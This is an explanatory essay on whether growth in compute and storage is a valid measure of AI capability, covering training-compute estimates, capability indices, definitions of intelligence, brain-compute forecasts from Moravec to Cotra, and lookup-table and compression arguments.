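# Growth in compute and storage as a measure of AI capability

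## What is counted, and what would make it a valid measure

Compute is the computation used to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Storage is the capacity to hold information, whether on disk, in a chip's working memory or inside the system itself. Both have grown enormously, and outsiders can often estimate them without access to the system, so people who have to judge AI rely on them. Forecasters ask when computers will match the processing power of a human brain, companies advertise the size of their data centres, and some laws attach duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. These people mainly want to know what the systems can do, and they use the amount of resources as a proxy.

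Most of the evidence on whether growth in compute and storage is a good measure of AI capability concerns large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. After training, each answer the model gives takes more computation, called inference compute.

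### Speeds, totals and capacities

Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the computation used in a training run is measured in total FLOP. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the total. The petaflop/s-day, another common unit, is a total, although its name looks like a speed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines it as 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

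The hardware a company has also differs from the hardware a given run uses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) shows the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that is no longer near the frontier. Meta's cluster held about 24,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and the run used up to 16,000 of them. In the main configuration, each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, which was 41% of its rated speed, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another.

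| What someone might count | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Speed of the installed chips, as rated | about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Speed the run achieved | about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Disk | 240 petabytes |
| Working memory of the chips in use | about 1.3 petabytes |
| Parameters | 405 billion, or about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each |

The two speeds, the working-memory total and the gigabytes are calculated from Meta's figures. The run achieved a little over a quarter of the cluster's rated speed. It would have needed about 18 days with every installed chip running at its rated speed, but needed about 67 at the achieved speed, not counting time lost to breakdowns. Meta logged 419 unexpected breakdowns in one 54-day period. Anyone who estimates training compute from a list of installed chips therefore has to guess how many of them a run used and how busy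 they were.

The storage rows differ even more. The disk holds, among other things, checkpoints, which are snapshots of a run that let engineers restart it after a failure. The working memory holds whatever the chips are operating on at that moment. Only the parameters make up the finished model, and the disk could hold about 300,000 copies of them. So "storage grew tenfold" could mean more disk space, chips with more memory, or a larger model.

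### Estimating a training run from two numbers

Hardly anyone counts a run's operations one by one. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six comes from following one parameter while one token passes through the model. The parameter multiplies an incoming value, and the program adds the result to a running sum: two operations. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, thus costs about 2N operations per token. Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. Kaplan and colleagues put its cost at about twice that of the forward pass, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the reason: the program must compute two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate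 values, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. That adds 4N, for 6N per token.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 440,000 petaflop/s-days. Meta's paper gives the same total, which may well come from the same formula.

The estimate leaves out some mostly small terms, including attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier tokens. The GPT-3 paper justifies leaving out attention by noting that it typically took under 10% of the total in the models the paper covers. The approximation was fair for the models of 2020, but it gets worse as models handle more text at once. With Llama's dimensions, the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give puts the neglected part at about 4% of the forward pass for the 8,192-token stretches of Meta's main training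 stage, and about 40% in the later stage, which extended the stretches to about 131,000 tokens.

N can also be counted in more than one way. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses 6ND for such models but counts only the parameters active per token as N. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have a very large parameter count but modest training compute. Parameter count and training compute can also differ widely in ordinary models, because D varies so much. In the same paper's list, Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, is estimated at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly eight times the 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens.

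The token count D is also not fully comparable between models. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed the way it splits text into tokens, and the average English token in its sample grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. The same token count, and so the same FLOP, covers about 24% more text in Llama 3.

### Scoring what a system can do

Capability here means success on tasks. Researchers usually test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can't measure differences in capability well when scores are near the top or bottom of its scale. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and at 1% on a set of mock maths competition problems. Comparing two models also requires results from the same benchmark.

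The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by putting all the models and all the benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They suppose that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope fixes how quickly scores climb on either side. The researchers took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Overlap does the work: if model A beats B on an easy test and C beats A on a hard one, the fit can place C above B although the two never met.

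The fit uses neither compute nor release date. An index built on an assumed link between compute and performance would be useless for testing that link.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, since stretching or shifting all its numbers together leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius, differences are meaningful, but a model at 150 is not "25% more capable" than one at 120. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B at about 128, and it scored 10% on the mock competition problems, while GPT-5 on a medium setting, at 150, scored 87%. GPT-5 on that setting scored 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

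Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification, and Ho and colleagues say that the assumption behind it is false. For example, Claude models did better than they predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. In defence of a single number, benchmarks mostly agree on how models rank. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields. Epoch points out that some of this agreement arises because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The index seems safe enough for comparing models released years apart, but less reliable for close rivals.

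A time horizon gives capability in a more tangible unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people with the relevant skills on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. At that rate, a one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, not that it works for an hour. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results, the scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The fitted formula gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5.

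### Two definitions of intelligence

Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons all score a system on its successes, regardless of the resources it used. People have long disagreed about whether this is right because they disagree about what intelligence is.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled a large number of existing definitions down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is a weighted sum,

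Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

taken over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward that the agent π can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight and simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low value, since chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere. A crude program that learns from trial and error in many simple settings ranks above it.

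Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resources out of the formula because they consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency, meaning intelligence per unit of computation, matters as a separate quantity.

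The weights are contested. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, that underlies the weighting. The definition is also hard to apply because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from it "is not straightforward".

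Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the worry that skill is for sale. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a given task, and the result shows little about how the system would cope with a new one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Schematically, it is the average over a chosen set of tasks of

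skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test requires behaviour very different from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

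Chollet's formula, as it stands, does not count compute against a system. Its denominator is information. Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as terms that one could add, but leaves them out, so a developer who used ten times the FLOP on the same data and reached the same skill would get the same score. Tokens are not quite the same as experience, because repeated or irrelevant data adds nothing to the denominator. Still, much of the growth in training compute has come with growth in data (Llama 2 had 1.8 trillion training tokens, Llama 3 over 15 trillion). To the extent that the extra data carries relevant new information, a system needs a larger gain in skill before the formula registers any gain in intelligence.

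*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one way in which intelligence shows. Forecasters and lawmakers use "capability" in a sense closer to Legg and Hutter's definition, because a system that can write a working cyberattack is a concern however inefficiently it learned to. Neither definition includes compute as a part of intelligence. If the two are correlated, that is because of how people currently build AI, and the correlation has to be established with evidence.

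### From an input to a measure

Suppose a language school wants to know how well its pupils speak French. Hours of lessons are an input because they help produce the ability. If the school sorts new pupils into classes by hours of lessons, it is also using hours as a proxy, an easily observed substitute for the ability itself. A conversation exam comes much closer to a measure, since the score depends on how well pupils speak. Compute is usually both an input and a proxy, and being easy to count precisely does not make it a measure. Offspring can be counted too, but Legg and Hutter joke that if animals' success were judged by that number, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

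For a resource count to serve as a valid measure of capability it should pass five tests.

Ordering is the weakest requirement, which means only that more of the resource should go with more capability. Engine size meets it only roughly as a measure of top speed, because a lorry has a bigger engine than a sports car but is slower. A regulator who just wants to identify the most capable models needs little more than ordering, although exceptions near the cut-off will put some models on the wrong side of it.

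Forecasters also need scale, meaning that equal growth in the resource marks an equal gain in capability, because they want to predict how much capability a given amount of growth will add. Equal growth can mean equal multiples instead of equal added amounts. When an amplifier goes from 10 to 20 watts, and then from 100 to 200, a listener hears two steps of about the same size, although the second added ten times as many watts. People nearly always measure growth in compute in multiples, usually factors of ten (orders of magnitude). Whether equal growth marks equal gains also depends on how capability is measured. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear progress on the index is then exponential growth in hours, so a claim that gains are "steady" or "accelerating" means little until the speaker says which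 measure of capability they are using.

If compute or storage is to measure AI capability, its relation to capability should stay stable over time, or at least change in a way that someone can correct for. Petrol sales, for example, were once a decent guide to how far people drove, but as engines improved, a litre carried a car further, and figures from different decades stopped being comparable. Any claim that a particular number of FLOP marks a particular level of capability depends on this kind of stability.

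Coverage means that the count includes the resources that matter. The 6ND formula leaves some out even for Llama 3. It gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve its smaller ones after their main training. The larger model's own training run took about fifty times as much compute, and the smaller model's total includes none of it.

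The last test is robustness, meaning whether the relation survives once people aim at the number. A call centre that pays staff by the number of calls they finish will soon have many short calls and unhappy customers, even if that number tracked good work well before pay depended on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Capability scores have the same weakness because developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) do so more aggressively than others. So when compute and test scores diverge, the scores may be at fault.

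## The argument from hardware as powerful as a brain

People forecast AI from hardware long before language models existed. In the oldest version of the argument, they estimated when a computer would match the processing power of the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence.

1. The brain performs about N operations per second.
2. Affordable computers will reach N operations per second by a given date.
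3. Machine intelligence will follow soon after.

The argument assumes only that a machine as fast as a brain can soon do what a brain does. It doesn't require compute to track capability at other speeds. But the assumption has to hold no matter who writes the software or when.

### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated N from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and robot vision programs did work similar to the retina's, so he could compare the two. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. That gives

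10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

for the retina. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large, so he arrived at 10^14 instructions per second for the whole. (He writes this as 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second.) An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the other uncertainties are much bigger than the difference.

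The weak step is scaling up from the retina to the brain by size. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12 instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate, based on neuron count, that came to 10^13. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he calls the scaling a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The 10^14 figure also assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

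Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the chess computer that narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so its chess play was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed to win, a third might have seemed plausible too.

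The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The other methods scale up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did, set an upper limit from the brain's energy use, or look at how much information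 its parts exchange. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was less than 10%. He added that this assumes the right software, which might be very hard to create.

The chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B have a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each, which makes them a convenient yardstick.

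| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Equivalent in Meta's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier estimate | 10^13 | 1/100 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1/10 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 1 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 20 |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from mechanisms | 10^17 | 100 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10^21 | 1,000,000 |

Carlsmith's range based on the brain's mechanisms alone spans a factor of 10,000. For comparison, a human brain has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

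### When the hardware arrived

The hardware forecasts were the most successful part of the argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected supercomputers with 10^13 operations per second by about 2010. Yudkowsky dates their arrival to 2008. That looks too late, since Japan's Earth Simulator reached about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002.

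Moravec predicted in a 1998 paper that a $1,000 machine would reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 4090, at about $1,600, rated at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. Moravec's forecast was very close for one made 24 years earlier. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2023, which is about 240 times the card's rated speed. The card runs faster at the lower precision that many AI programs can use, but it still falls well short of Kurzweil's figure.

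Large errors in N change the predicted date relatively little, because hardware improves exponentially. If speed per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, the 200-fold gap between his estimate and Kurzweil's changes the date by less than eight years. If it doubles every two years, the difference is about fifteen years. Forecasters could therefore feel fairly confident about the decade in which hardware would match the brain, even if they were very unsure of N.

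By 2024 the hardware in large data centres far exceeded all the central estimates for the brain. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B achieved 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which equals 66,000 brains by Moravec's 1998 figure or 330 by Kurzweil's. Nobody thinks the resulting model had the abilities of even 330 people.

This comparison is a little unfair, however, because the run trained the model, and a trained model needs far less compute to answer. At about two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. Producing ten tokens a second, faster than people speak, takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than even Moravec's earlier estimate for the brain. So a model that can converse and write working code runs on less than a brain's worth of compute by most estimates, although training it took vastly more. The original argument has only one N, for running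 a mind, and leaves out the compute needed to produce it.

### Does intelligence follow?

In the book chapter *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." His evidence was the history of his field. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept working with about 1 MIPS. Their funding had shrunk and later had to cover more research groups, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

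Chess was an exception because computer companies kept lending their best machines to run chess programs. The programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew about ten-million-fold. Moravec attributed some of the improvement to a few good ideas and to stored openings and endings, but most of it to speed.

This history fits the claim that hardware was holding AI back, but methods changed along with hardware, so their effects can't be separated. Moravec himself writes that programs for reading printed text on 10-MIPS computers relied on hand-designed features, while those on 100-MIPS computers could learn new typefaces from examples.

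Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake programs with built-in human knowledge. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had repeatedly built in such knowledge and it had helped only for a while. If Sutton is right, researchers short of ideas can still make progress by waiting for faster computers. But someone first has to invent a method that can use the extra computation, and Sutton does not estimate how much capability a given increase in computation would add.

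Yudkowsky gives an example from a time when researchers lacked a method that could make good use of more computation. In the late 2000s the film company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings. The leading entry of 2007 combined 107 separate models. A modern researcher might train one much larger model instead, but at the time wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work.

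In theory, enough computation can replace nearly all knowledge of how to build a mind. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The description takes only a few lines and requires no knowledge of language, vision or brains.

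However, no real computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure exactly. Hutter also described a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. The computation it needs for each decision grows roughly as 2 to the power of the maximum length in bits, which is a factor of 10^301 for programs of 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text. So AIXI supports the idea that computation can replace insight, but it doesn't help estimate what a computer as powerful as a brain could do.

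Yudkowsky's main objection is that the brain argument addresses only one of the three things that determine when human-level AI arrives. Forecasters can plot the computing power available over time, but they have no comparable graph of how much people know about building minds, and they don't know how much computing power AI would require at each level of knowledge. In his view, that requirement falls every year as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when available computing power rises to meet it. The brain provides one data point on the requirement, for a method (evolved neurons) that nobody is using.

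Yudkowsky argues that such comparisons could also justify absurd predictions. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and compensate by working in parallel, whereas a chip performs billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true, so he is confident that a skilled enough designer could match a brain with fewer operations.

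Moravec cites a theorem prover called EQP as a success for faster hardware, and it illustrates the point better than he may have intended. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which a human brain would get through in a second and a half by Moravec's estimate. I think most readers of the chess record would agree that the comparison with watts still goes too far, since extra operations made the same kind of chess program play better, which extra watts alone would never have done.

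### Adding the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to repair the argument by estimating what it would take to train a brain-like system as well as run it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central formula is

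training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when working at human speed. Cotra set its central value at 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for designs less refined than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, which she derived from F and the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K and α are constants that describe how the amount of training data grows with model size.

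H, the effective horizon, is the time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word but might be years for a skill such as long-term planning. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so her median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Even the lowest estimate amounts to 10^15 seconds, or about 30 million years, of experience at human speed.

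Cotra combined these estimates with other "anchors". According to Epoch AI's summary, these include all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, an anchor based on the human genome, and the computation a brain performs on the way to adulthood, up to age 32. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 38 times as much computation without transforming the economy, so the 32-year anchor, taken literally, was too low.

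Finally, Cotra projected spending on AI, the price of computation and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting odds as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky replied that Cotra had corrected the choice of biological quantity but kept the underlying mistake. He didn't believe that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent the invention of new methods. If the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, then researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go professionals, with only 8 to 16 times its compute. He found this absurd because the methods of 2006 couldn't make good use of that much compute.

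In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. He argued that if a known brute-force method would become affordable around the middle of the century, someone would probably find that method or a cheaper one by then. He also quoted Cotra's statement that her model estimates when enough computation will be attainable and doesn't directly estimate when transformative AI will arrive. He thought Moravec deserved more credit too, because most people in 1988 would have dismissed the subject altogether.

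The bound only holds if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, and guessed that scaling up the exact GPT design would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against his guess but doesn't strictly refute it, since developers changed the training as well as the scale. He also doubted that mixtures of experts would lead anywhere, and mentioned them only to illustrate how a method that needs less compute might invalidate Cotra's figures. They are now common, which supports his general point.

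In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) used more than five years of data to trace Cotra's error mainly to algorithmic progress. In her model, effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of its use, grew 3.6-fold a year, while a later review based on Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Putting the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model moved its forecast for human-level AI to 2030.

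Scott Alexander considers this a partial vindication because correcting one or two inputs brings the forecast into line with what people now expect. But matching current expectations is a weaker test than matching what actually happens. The input that went wrong measured how much a given amount of computation can do, and Cotra said she had spent the least time on it. The estimates of spending and hardware prices, which are closest to a plain count of resources, held up fairly well.

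### What brains show about size

If processing power measured capability, brain size should too, at least roughly. Among people, the link is weak. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. However, adult brains don't differ much in size, and a narrow range tends to hide a relation that would show up over a wider one.

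Comparing species covers a wider range of brain sizes, but there are exceptions to the rule that larger brains are more capable. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, so Moravec's scaling by size would give it about three times the processing power. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, against about 86 billion in a human's. Nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, where humans have about 16 billion.

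Counting only cortical neurons puts humans back ahead of elephants, but not ahead of long-finned pilot whales. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that these whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, roughly twice the human number. Adjusting the count further until humans come first would mean choosing the resource to fit the known ranking. Whales may also be more capable than people think, since nobody has a test that is fair to both species.

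Yudkowsky discussed the returns on brain size in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and he thought that differences in the brain's algorithms probably explained most of the gap in ability. But he didn't dismiss size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the long growth of our ancestors' brains suggests that the benefits of extra tissue continued to outweigh the energy it used. Better algorithms may have made that tissue more useful. As in Moravec's history of AI, hardware and method improved together, so we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

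The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite and now affordable amount of processing power, given the right program. It doesn't set a minimum, since better programs might need less. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. But for people working with the knowledge of their own time, hardware can be a hard limit. On a 1-MIPS computer of the kind AI researchers had in 1990, the operations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about a trillion years. Even with Meta's cluster, though, the Netflix Prize contestants of 2007 would have needed someone to invent a way to use it.

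## What storage says about capability

The brain forecasts were mostly about speed, but a mind also needs to store what it knows. Storage can add to capability in two ways. A system can store an answer to every question it might be asked, or it can store something much smaller that lets it work out the answers.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up answers. Programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them makes sense throughout. When someone types a sentence to the machine, it finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. If the programmers have made the list correctly, the machine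 always answers sensibly. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply it gives.

The list grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With S sensible sentences to choose from at each step, there are S^n conversations of n sentences. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that S is 10^15, and allows about 100 sentences in an hour, so the list has

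(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

entries. In a more economical version, the programmers build a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the other person might say. Only that person's sentences then multiply the possibilities, and k exchanges need about 10^(15k) replies. The table below allows 100 bytes for a reply of 20 words and uses as its yardstick the 240 petabytes of disk that Meta had for Llama 3.

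| Exchanges | Replies to store | Bytes | Disks like Meta's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 10^17 | less than half of one |
| 2 | 10^30 | 10^32 | about 400 trillion |
| 50 (an hour) | 10^750 | 10^752 | about 4 × 10^734 |

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, got a much larger tree because he let the person type nonsense too. He limited the input to at most 85 words, mostly common ones, and still counted about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. He put the tree for 50 exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes, but his figures multiply out to more than 10^18,000.

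The size of the table doesn't defeat Block's argument, because he wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a logically possible counterexample is enough for that. He even thought the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, for instance, the machine's tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. McDermott doubts that the machine is a counterexample. Someone could in principle convert a program that models a mind into a table automatically, and then it isn't obvious why the program should count as intelligent and the table not.

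If capability means success on tasks, the table machine is very capable, whether or not it is intelligent. Storage can therefore replace thinking, much as computation replaces knowledge in AIXI, but the amount required is similarly absurd. Multiplying the storage by ten extends the conversation the table can cover by only one fifteenth of an exchange. Any real system that can talk sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than lookup, and the size of its storage doesn't show how well it does that.

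### Compression as a sign of intelligence

McDermott mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal that a program taking a conversation test should also have to be of reasonable size. The program would then have to compress its information about the world, which a table of replies doesn't do. On this view, conversing as well as a huge table while storing far less is a sign of intelligence.

Compression depends on prediction. A program that gives the next letter of a text a probability p can encode that letter in −log2(p) bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A program that treats the 26 letters and the space as equally likely needs about 4.8 bits for each character. One that gives u a probability of 98% after a q needs only 0.03 bits to encode the u. Predicting the end of a sentence about the capital of France also requires some knowledge of geography.

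Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, now one gigabyte. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so contestants can't hide the text inside it. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the gigabyte to about 111 megabytes, compared with about 320 for the ordinary program gzip. Their program can't hold a conversation or solve problems. Llama 3.1 405B would predict the text far better, but its 810 gigabytes would count towards the total. The prize's limits on memory and running time also rule out models of that size.

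When a model's size isn't counted against it, compression is strongly linked to capability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) reports a correlation of about −0.95 between the bits per character that about 30 open language models needed for a text and their average benchmark scores. But bits per character are a kind of test score, since they measure how well a model predicts, so the correlation doesn't show that a model with more storage is more capable.

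### How much people remember

Estimates of human memory differ by a factor of almost a million. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used experiments in which people read texts or looked at pictures and later took memory tests. They retained roughly one or two bits per second of study. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, that comes to about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

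Moravec instead based his estimate on the brain's synapses. He took the brain to have 10^14 of them and supposed that each could hold one byte, which makes 100 terabytes. Landauer's figure covers what people can show they have retained, while Moravec's covers what the brain could hold if every synapse stored something different. The gap resembles the one between the capacity of Meta's disks and the size of the finished Llama model. However, nobody knows how much of the brain's capacity is redundant and how much holds things that Landauer's tests would miss, such as how to ride a bicycle. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has so much more hardware than the facts require.

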